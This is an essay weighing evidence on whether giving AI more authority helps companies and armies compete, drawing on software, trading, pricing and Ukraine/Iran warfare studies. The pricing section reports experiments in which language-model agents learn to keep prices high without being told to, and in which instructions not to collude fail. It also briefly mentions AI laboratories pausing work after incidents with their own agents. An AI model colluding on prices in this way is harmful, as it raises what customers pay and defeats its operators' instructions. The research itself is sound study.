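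Yu and colleagues say repeatedly that their results are correlations and don't show that AI raised profits. A profitable firm can more easily afford AI, and a well-run one may adopt it earlier.

### Why performance may fall before it rises

A J-curve is a dip in performance followed by a rise above the starting level. Performance falls at first because a firm has to pay for data systems, training and reorganisation before it saves anything, and because the changes disrupt work that used to run smoothly. MIT Sloan quotes the economist Kristina McElheran as saying that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that established firms find the change particularly hard.

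*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found a J-curve in American factories. Factories became less productive after they introduced AI, but early adopters later grew faster on average. Factories that introduced AI also accumulated unfinished goods, bought robots and shed workers, which suggests that the productivity losses came from real disruption and not just measurement error. The data predates today's language models, and AI was still uncommon, with only 22.8% of plants using any in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

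McElheran and colleagues found the later growth among early adopters that had survived the dip. Suppose ten equal firms adopt AI, two of them fail, and the other eight grow by 20%. A study of the survivors would report a 20% gain, but the ten firms together would be 4% smaller than before. This survivorship bias affects most success stories about delegation, because failed companies rarely publish case studies.

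Proponents of heavy delegation can reasonably use the J-curve to explain weak early results, since the gains may need several more years. But this also makes their claim harder to test, because they can attribute almost any bad result to the curve's initial dip. A firm in the dip is also temporarily worse off than a rival that waited. If the dip lasts three years and customers switch quickly, the rival may win before the gains arrive.

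### From more code to more customers

Firms may also gain little because an improvement in one task leads to a smaller improvement in what customers receive. Software is the best place to look for this, since developers adopted AI early and their tools keep detailed records. The basic unit in many of these records is the pull request, a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

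In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, 2.09 times as many.

Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase, although other methods give smaller effects. Developers produced only about 12% more when they first adopted AI, and output then grew as they kept using it. The gain was 44% in code from 2022 or later and 12% in older code, though the gain in older code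 could be due to chance.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were probably not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending and plenty of new code, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. Spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month, which is probably still far less than a developer's salary.

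A pull request is only one step towards a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured each stage of software production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the effect of adopting all three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

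| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits increased by 180%, but released software increased by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work in the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other.

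In a simplified version of their model, A is the AI's output and H is the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, final output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling A raises final output by 21%, and even unlimited A raises it by only 26%. However much the AI produces, final output can't double unless human effort rises by more than about 59%.

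The estimate supports the view, held by proponents of heavy delegation, that people become the bottleneck. They would conclude that a firm should hand the human stages to AI as well, but the estimate doesn't show that AI would do those stages well enough to replace people.

Even released software may not find users. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any of the four, judging by downloads or ratings. The average new app therefore attracted fewer users in the stores that had more new apps. A company could still gain if its apps drew users away from a competitor's. The data doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where faster coding may be worth more.

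Surveys of whole companies show a similar gap. The consulting firm McKinsey received 1,719 responses to its 2026 survey. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that 37% of respondents said AI had affected earnings at all, the same share as a year before. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) put the share at 39% in McKinsey's November 2025 report, so it may have fallen slightly. Either way, it didn't rise during a year when large companies increased their use of AI agents. The answers are the respondents' own judgements and count even tiny effects, so the survey can't show how much the successful companies gained.

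### Who uses AI most, and with how much authority

AI use is uneven both between and within companies. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, to the financial accounts of American public companies. The median customer had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for companies without the product. Within companies, early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user, while executives sent fewer than average.

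This study also offers direct evidence of reverse causation, in which good performance leads to AI use. Chatterji and colleagues found that companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise afterwards, even among companies of similar size in the same industry. A survey taken after adoption would find that ChatGPT customers were more productive, but at least part of that lead existed before they signed up. However, McElheran and colleagues found that a factory's earlier productivity didn't predict its use of AI. Chatterji and colleagues work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. Some of the companies without ChatGPT Enterprise may also have used other AI products.

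None of these figures measures how much authority companies give AI, though surveys about agents come slightly closer. McKinsey's survey report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks the figures down by function, with 12% of respondents scaling agents in information technology but only 3% in manufacturing. These figures don't show how many companies have stopped requiring human approval.

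Records of who reviewed a change are better evidence, because they show what people did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial, and the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the study, the company began to let AI approve some changes by itself.

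This is a clear case of a firm giving AI more authority because people couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The company could instead have kept human review at 89% of pull requests with about 31% more reviews than its staff did. Maintaining the share that received written comments would have required nearly twice as many of these more careful reviews. That would have been expensive, but the company's output had nearly doubled, so it could have paid for them.

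He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse, so the lighter review did no obvious harm. They warn that this measure would miss many defects and any code that became harder to maintain. They also didn't compare the company's sales with those of its rivals, so even this unusually detailed study can't show whether the lighter review gave the company a competitive advantage.

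AI's work in public software projects often gets no recorded review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing that occurred. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people made with AI were also closed without explicit review. Developers who owned little of a project's code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The person directing the AI may have checked the change before submitting it, which would leave no review on record. Businesses might also behave differently, because many public projects have no customers to lose.

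### The AI laboratories

AI laboratories probably delegate more work to AI than any other companies. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

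Anthropic reports these figures about itself and sells the product they make look good. It also used its own models to rate the research. The figures for code are also hard to compare over time. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent of the code". That range already included the figure for May 2026.

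Despite this delegation, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites an estimate that AI wrote about 30% of American developers' Python functions by the end of 2024, while adopting AI was associated with only 3.6% more code contributions. Some of what AI writes replaces code that a developer would have written nearly as quickly, and some adds work for the people who check it. Research at an AI laboratory also depends on computing power and how long experiments take.

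Using AI for a wide range of work doesn't necessarily mean giving it much authority at these companies either. Humans supervise the research that Claude leads. At Google, AI generated more than a quarter of new code by October 2024, and engineers reviewed and accepted it. Laboratories have also paused some of their AI work after incidents involving their own agents, which offsets some of the time they save.

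An AI laboratory can use its newest model before anyone else, an advantage other firms can't buy. If that model speeds up the development of the next one, even a short head start could matter. But the laboratory's closest competitors have new models of their own and delegate heavily too. The laboratories' rapid sales growth doesn't show whether delegating gives them an advantage, because demand for the AI they sell would have raised their revenue even if people had written all the code.

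### Klarna and Block

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became a well-known example of replacing staff with AI. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

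Klarna kept using AI, however. In November 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved the company $60 million. Klarna seems to still delegate most of the same kinds of work to AI, but it has restored a human option where customers wanted one. This suggests that a firm that delegates too much can correct the mistake without losing all its gains. But the savings are Klarna's own estimate, and competing lenders can also use AI for customer service.

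Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced a larger cut in February 2026. It said it would eliminate more than 4,000 jobs, close to half its workforce, and its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do the work. The share price rose sharply, but that shows what investors expected, and lower wage costs can please them even if the remaining staff later fail to keep up. Block had also hired rapidly during the pandemic, so it might have cut many of these jobs without AI.

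Block also illustrates how loosely delegation and layoffs are connected. Yu and colleagues gave it a score of 4 for 2025, below dozens of companies that made no comparable cuts. They list large job losses at Oracle, Amazon and Dell in the same quarter, most of which the companies blamed on AI, but they found no sign that employment shrank at heavy adopters as a group. Chief executives have a reason to credit AI for layoffs, because doing so sounds more forward-looking than admitting they hired too many people.

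### Data that could settle the question

A randomised trial of whole companies would be ideal but hard to arrange. A study of ordinary business records could come fairly close if it directly measured how much authority companies give AI. A company's systems can log whether a person approved each decision, how long that person spent on it and how much money was at stake. Researchers could then calculate what share of decisions took effect without a person's approval, much as He and colleagues used software logs to find out when each developer started using AI.

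They would also need firms to change that share for reasons unrelated to their performance. An insurer with hundreds of local offices could introduce automatic payment of claims in a few offices at a time, chosen by lottery. A law that required human approval in one American state but not in its neighbour would provide another comparison. In either case, researchers should compare offices that use the same AI with and without human approval. Most existing studies compare heavy users of AI with firms that barely use it, so they can't separate the effect of giving AI more authority from the effect of using it more widely.

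The study would have to track market share as well as profit, include offices and firms that close, and run long enough to get past the initial drop in performance in a J-curve.

Such a study would also need a large sample. In Dosi and colleagues' European data, growth rates within an industry had a standard deviation of 20% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in one year's growth, researchers would need about 250 firms in each group if the standard deviation were 20%, and about 1,000 if it were 40%. Yu and colleagues had 19 firms outside technology with deep adoption, and could not tell how many of them had let AI act alone.

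## Trading and pricing, where machines already decide

Company records seldom show whether a person approved a decision. This is clearer in share trading and parts of retail, where software has placed orders and changed prices without human approval for years, often in competition with other firms' software. Most of this software is much simpler than advanced AI, and the classic studies use data from the 2000s and 2010s.

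### The race to trade first

In the 1990s, people still handled most financial trades. Software now handles most trades, and trading has become cheaper on the whole. Some firms, known as high-frequency traders, use software to react to public news before anyone else.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the race for speed to the way exchanges process orders. Futures contracts on the S&P 500 index trade in Chicago, while a fund that holds the shares in that index trades in New York, and their prices should move together. Suppose a firm in New York has offered to sell shares of the fund at $100 when the futures price jumps, so that its offer is now two cents too low. The firm sends a message to cancel the offer, and other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes these messages one at a time. If the cancellation arrives first,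 the firm avoids the loss. Otherwise the first buyer gains two cents a share at the firm's expense, and the other buyers get nothing, even if their orders arrive only a millionth of a second later.

In a hypothetical example, five equally fast firms compete for 100,000 a day in such gains, so each expects 20,000. One then spends 15,000 a day on a faster connection, wins every race and keeps 85,000, while the others earn nothing. If they all buy the same connection, each wins 20,000 again but keeps only 5,000 after paying for it. Any firm that stopped paying would lose every race. The total stays at 100,000 because faster connections don't change how often or how far prices jump.

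The history of the Chicago and New York trade fits this account. According to the summary in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015), a typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the available profit hardly changed. Budish and colleagues estimated it at about $75 million a year.

Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured such races across a whole market using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included orders and cancellations that came too late, which ordinary trading data leaves out. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had about one race a minute. The winner's lead was most often 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the average race was worth about £2. Races made up 22% of trading volume in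 these shares. They estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

A person takes around 200,000 microseconds just to react to a signal, so a firm that required human approval for each trade would lose almost every race. Human approval does make a firm uncompetitive here, because speed decides who wins. The firm can also see almost at once whether a trade made money, which lets it correct a bad strategy before the losses grow.

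A firm must now delegate fully to machines to compete in these races. The six most active firms won 82% of the races in London and accounted for 87% of the losses, so they were often beating one another. They are well ahead of slower traders, but they have to keep spending to keep up with each other.

Much of their gain comes from trading against those slower traders' outdated offers. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races work like a tax of 0.53 basis points on other trading, or £53 on every £1 million, so the cost to an individual investor is small. A pension fund whose committee takes a week to choose its investments can easily afford that if the committee chooses well. Keeping people in charge is therefore an enormous disadvantage for a firm that makes its money from these races, but a slight one for most other investors.

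An exchange could also end the race by changing its rules. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose collecting orders and processing them together in an auction, for example every tenth of a second. A lead of 5 microseconds would then matter for only about one piece of news in 20,000, and firms would have to compete on price instead. Large exchanges have not adopted the idea. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim argue that these exchanges have little reason to, because they make money by selling faster access.

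### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American firm that carried out share orders for other brokers' customers, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. In late July, its staff had made a mistake installing new code in the system that sent orders to exchanges. That system still contained a function that Knight no longer used. When the market opened, some orders triggered this function, which didn't register when an order had been filled and kept sending more orders.

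The SEC, the US securities regulator, found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* that Knight Capital was trying to fill 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes, its system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. A rival, Getco, took it over in 2013.

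Knight suffered a tail loss, one that is rare but enormous compared with routine gains. At £2 a race, a firm would have to win every race in FTSE 100 shares for about 11 years to earn the $460 million Knight lost. A comparison of trading firms in July 2012 would not have revealed the danger, because the faulty code had not yet run.

Knight's orders went out too fast for a person to approve each one, but a simple program could have prevented most of the loss by halting trading once purchases far exceeded what customers had ordered. An internal system had also emailed staff about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on the emails. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking safeguards that SEC rules required. Such safeguards cost little compared with the loss and barely slow a trading system, so a firm can use them and still compete.

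### Margins at German petrol stations

Petrol stations compete more slowly than traders, but many also let software set their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. The software's developers say most customers let it run without human intervention.

No public record showed which stations used the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from the stations' prices. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

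Better-run stations may have adopted the software first, so Assad and colleagues estimated its effect using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it, which they took as a sign of whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by Clark and Ershov, two members of the same team, reports that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase.

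Where two or three petrol stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing, and were then almost 40% higher than in places where none had. In an earlier version of the study, from 2020, Assad and colleagues looked at places with exactly two stations. They found that margins did not change when one station adopted it and rose 28% when both did.

The likely reason is that the software made price cuts pointless. A station that cuts its price in the morning can attract extra customers until the next day if its competitor checks prices once a day. If the competitor's software matches the cut within minutes, the station sells its petrol for less and gains almost no customers. Clark and Ershov report that where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a price cut immediately but no more likely to follow an increase.

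This fits poorly with the view that firms that delegate more outcompete others. When only one of two competing stations adopted pricing software, it earned no higher margin and its competitor suffered no visible harm. When both adopted it, both earned more at drivers' expense, but neither gained an advantage over the other. However, the study measured prices rather than sales, so a lone adopter may have won customers without raising its margin. The researchers also couldn't see whether stations in the same town used the same software, and they know of no direct evidence that any company broke competition law.

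### Profiting from a slower rival

Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that a firm can profit from having a faster pricing algorithm than its rival, even without collusion. They tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

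In one model of price competition, the slower shop knows that the faster one will respond to any price it sets by choosing its own most profitable price. A low price would only lead the faster shop to set a low price too, so the slower shop sets a higher one. The faster shop then charges slightly less and takes more of the customers.

The effect appears in a hypothetical market where two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing. Each shop sells 120 items, minus 10 for every unit of its own price, plus 8 for every unit of its rival's price.

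| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop, if both set prices at the same time | 10.00 | 1,000 |
| Faster shop, if it can respond to the other | 10.94 | 1,197 |
| Slower shop | 12.35 | 1,038 |

The faster shop has a competitive advantage, but the slower shop also earns more than before, so it is under no pressure to close or even to catch up. Brown and MacKay find that firms in their model prefer to have different speeds. They fitted a version of the model to the five retailers and estimated that the algorithms had raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumers' gains from buying by 4%.

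Sellers can buy this kind of speed cheaply. In a 2021 letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown noted that one company charged online sellers $249 a month to respond to competitors' prices within 90 seconds, or $79 for hourly changes. A seller only needs to be faster than its rival, so a shop whose manager approved new prices every afternoon would still have the advantage over one that changed them on Sundays.

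Human approval can matter more if the faster firm uses its algorithm as a threat. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a firm that commits to an algorithm that undercuts its rival whenever the rival charges less than a target price. The rival can't react before it is undercut, so it does best by keeping its price high, even if it cares only about immediate profit. The faster firm can then earn more than its share of what a cartel would make, and customers can be worse off than under a cartel. As with an aggressive manager appointed by a firm's owners, the threat is weaker if somebody might overrule the algorithm.

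### Prices that algorithms learn

In these models, a person has to write the rules, but some algorithms learn to keep prices high by themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had pairs of simple learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and learned only from their results. They settled on prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the other cut its own in response for a while before both returned to the high price. Economists disagree about whether such programs coordinate or just stop experimenting too soon.

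Language models reach high prices much faster. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which agents based on GPT-4 did so within 300 rounds, without being told to coordinate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

Lee put four agents in one market and told them only to maximise long-run profit. The experiment used the cheapest current models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each model allowed. When all four agents used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Gemini agents captured 72%, DeepSeek agents 24%, and GPT agents none, because they set prices so high that customers stopped buying.

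When Lee mixed the models, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high for everyone, but the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. As in Anthropic's marketplace, the same amount of delegation led to different results. Stronger models with more time to reason might behave differently.

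*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against older pricing algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. The language models earned more, mainly because they adapted quickly while their opponents were still experimenting. Some of the older algorithms needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to stabilize. But the language models' advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. A firm may therefore gain from advanced AI only while its competitors use poor software.

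When language models competed with each other, the outcome depended on how the researchers had set them up. Agents that chose a new price every round, after seeing their rivals' past prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices. A company could ask a person to approve each new pricing plan without slowing individual price changes. Bichler and colleagues note that some AI vendors already offer designs in which an agent prepares price changes and a person approves them.

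Telling an AI not to collude may not be enough. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which such instructions didn't reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

### What competition law can reach

In most countries, competition law targets agreements between firms. Clark and Ershov point out that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative usually breaks no law, even if the software learns to keep prices high.

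The American lawsuits that followed have mostly concerned software that competitors share. Tenants and others filed more than 20 suits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, and in November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of competing landlords' private data. A court dismissed a similar case against Las Vegas hotels, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Amazon is closer to Brown and MacKay's model, because the agency accuses a single company of using software that automatically reacts to other sellers' prices.

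If courts or legislators extend the law to algorithms that learn to keep prices high on their own, firms could lose part of the profit from delegating pricing to them. Gains from lower costs or better products would not face the same risk.

### From setting prices to running a company

Trading and pricing software has almost complete authority over a very narrow range of actions. It can place an order or change a price, while people decide which markets to enter, how much money to risk and when to replace the code. An AI that ran a company would also hire staff, sign contracts and choose investments.

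An AI making a company's long-term decisions would have far less chance to learn from its mistakes than one that trades. A trading firm can test a strategy in thousands of races to trade first in a single day, and judge each by the money it made. A company that builds a factory may wait five years to find out whether it was a good idea, and by then many other things will have changed. Many such decisions also affect safety, reputation and staff, so they can't be judged by a single figure.

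More advanced AI would not necessarily win the contests that fast software wins. A language model usually takes a second or more to answer, about 100,000 times as long as a typical winning lead in London. A firm that asked one to approve each trade would lose the race as surely as a firm that asked a person. The firm could instead use the model to design strategies between races, when its staff would have time to review them.

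Giving an AI broader authority also makes losses harder to limit. Knight could have capped the number of shares its system bought. A company would have no equally simple way to stop an AI manager from signing a bad ten-year contract or dismissing the engineers who understood a critical machine, and the company might not notice the damage for months.

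## War: evidence from Ukraine, the 2026 Iran campaign and simulated crises

Many military writers expect armies that wait for human approval to lose to faster opponents, just as trading firms that wait are beaten to the trade. Their argument goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than his opponent keeps him reacting to a situation that has already changed. In *On Hyperwar* (2017), the retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain predict that AI will speed up the cycle until people have almost no part in it. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reports that some Chinese military thinkers also expect combat to become too fast for human minds.

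In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its own machines only helped people while a rival's machines made decisions themselves, more quickly, even if badly. In this scenario, both sides use AI widely but differ in how much authority they give it.

The argument clearly holds for defence against missiles. If a ship's radar detects a missile 27 km away flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 90 seconds to respond. If the missile flies three times as fast, the crew has 30 seconds. Since about 1980, navies have therefore used guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves. The crew decides beforehand when to switch the gun on, and few things other than a missile fly at a warship that fast.

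Even this kind of delegation has killed friendly forces. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust it.

Faster decisions also don't help a defender who doesn't know about the attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American headquarters in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. According to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026), Army investigators found that no sensor had detected the drone, so an automatic gun couldn't have fired at it. Survivors said that commanders had ignored warnings about the building, though the investigators gave these complaints little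 weight. If the survivors are right, the most important decision was where to put the soldiers, and commanders didn't need a machine's speed to make it.

### Guiding drones past jammers in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. The pilot can lose the picture just before the drone arrives, when a jammer drowns out the radio signal or the drone drops too low to keep it. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot marks a target while the picture is still good. Software on the drone stores an image of the target, looks for it in each new frame, and steers towards it, so the drone can complete the attack without the pilot.

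Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. She reports that autonomous navigation, including on the final approach, raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian units could then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

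Guidance modules could greatly reduce the cost of each drone hit. One Ukrainian company sells a module for $300 (Steckler 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). Suppose a drone costs $500 without the module and succeeds 15% of the time. Each hit then costs about $3,300. With the module, the drone costs $800, but if it succeeds 75% of the time, each hit costs about $1,100.

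Bondar's figures are estimates from people who make, buy or use these drones, some of whom profit from selling the software. Nobody assigned guided and unguided drones at random, so the guided ones may have gone to better units or easier targets. A strike also counted as a hit if it landed within what Ukrainian forces considered a reasonable distance of the target. But guidance would be worth buying even if it worked much less well than Bondar reports. In the example, it pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 15% to just over 24%.

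The software takes over flying and aiming, while a person usually still picks the target. Bondar found that people in the Ukrainian forces still decided whether to attack, and operators could override the software. Removing soldiers from the battlefield doesn't necessarily give AI more authority. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely.

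Here, delegation helps much more with jamming than with slow decisions. The pilot has already chosen the target, but jamming prevents the pilot from relaying that choice to the drone. Delegation also helps with a shortage of skilled pilots. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day, whereas Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler's sources that an ordinary pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. For an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy, the shorter training may matter as much as the higher hit rate.

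### Cables instead of autonomy

A cable is a much simpler answer to jamming. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies and sends its video through it, so a jammer can't interrupt the connection. The pilot keeps full control until the drone hits. But the cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range.

According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russia and Ukraine both had trouble with drones that home in on targets by themselves, and both turned to fibre-optic drones instead. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that small drones' cameras couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas Bondar had reported an average of 1 km in combat. The gap may be due to different drones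 and cameras, but it is another reason to treat her success rates with caution.

By August 2026, according to Steckler, many small drones used some AI, and a growing number were controlled through fibre-optic cables. The vast majority were still far from autonomous, and every system needed at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which it probably wouldn't have done if software could replace them. A Ukrainian fibre-optic model also won a Pentagon competition for cheap attack drones, with over $1 billion in contracts at stake. It scored 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The result shows that a weapon under full human control can compete, but not that fibre beats AI in combat, because the judges also considered ease of use and speed of production.

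Russia has used a drone that reportedly finds and selects its own targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In the spring of 2025, Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of them a day. Ukraine later said it was using about 9,000 drones of all kinds a day. No public data compares the Russian drone's results with those of drones that people steer, so it is unclear whether letting the drone choose and strike targets on its own helps.

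Neither side has kept a lead for long. Russia introduced drones that could lock onto a target in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own in March 2024. Russia then moved ahead with fibre-optic drones, and Ukraine was racing to catch up a year later. Bondar says engineers can copy an enemy's hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the software harder. An army that stopped adapting would suffer badly, but because both sides have target guidance, most of the gains from it have gone towards keeping up with the enemy.

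### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The American campaign against Iran tested AI at a different stage of combat, the choice of targets. Planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, described it to Democracy Now! as a kind of Google Earth for war, with dots marking places and details about what is there.

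The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, credited AI tools with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also insisted that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, so by his account AI was used widely but had little formal authority.

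According to one intelligence official cited by Steckler, planners could once process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised that to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. These are estimates of capacity, and the public doesn't know how carefully anyone checked each target.

Most of this capacity probably went unused. The armed forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, while planners could process roughly 15 times as many. The older system could also have handled 340 a day. Going from 100 targets a day to 1,000 may have mattered, but after that something else limited the campaign, perhaps the supply of aircraft and missiles or of targets worth hitting. Faster planning could still have helped against mobile missile launchers, which may leave before a slow planner has finished.

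Faster analysis can also be less accurate. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a 2024 report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Palantir and the Pentagon have changed the system since, so the figure may no longer apply. But an army that processes ten times as many targets and gets a larger share of them wrong will make more than ten times as many mistakes unless somebody catches them.

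### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the attack killed at least 175 people. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* later put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

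The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images taken years before the attack showed a wall around the school, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

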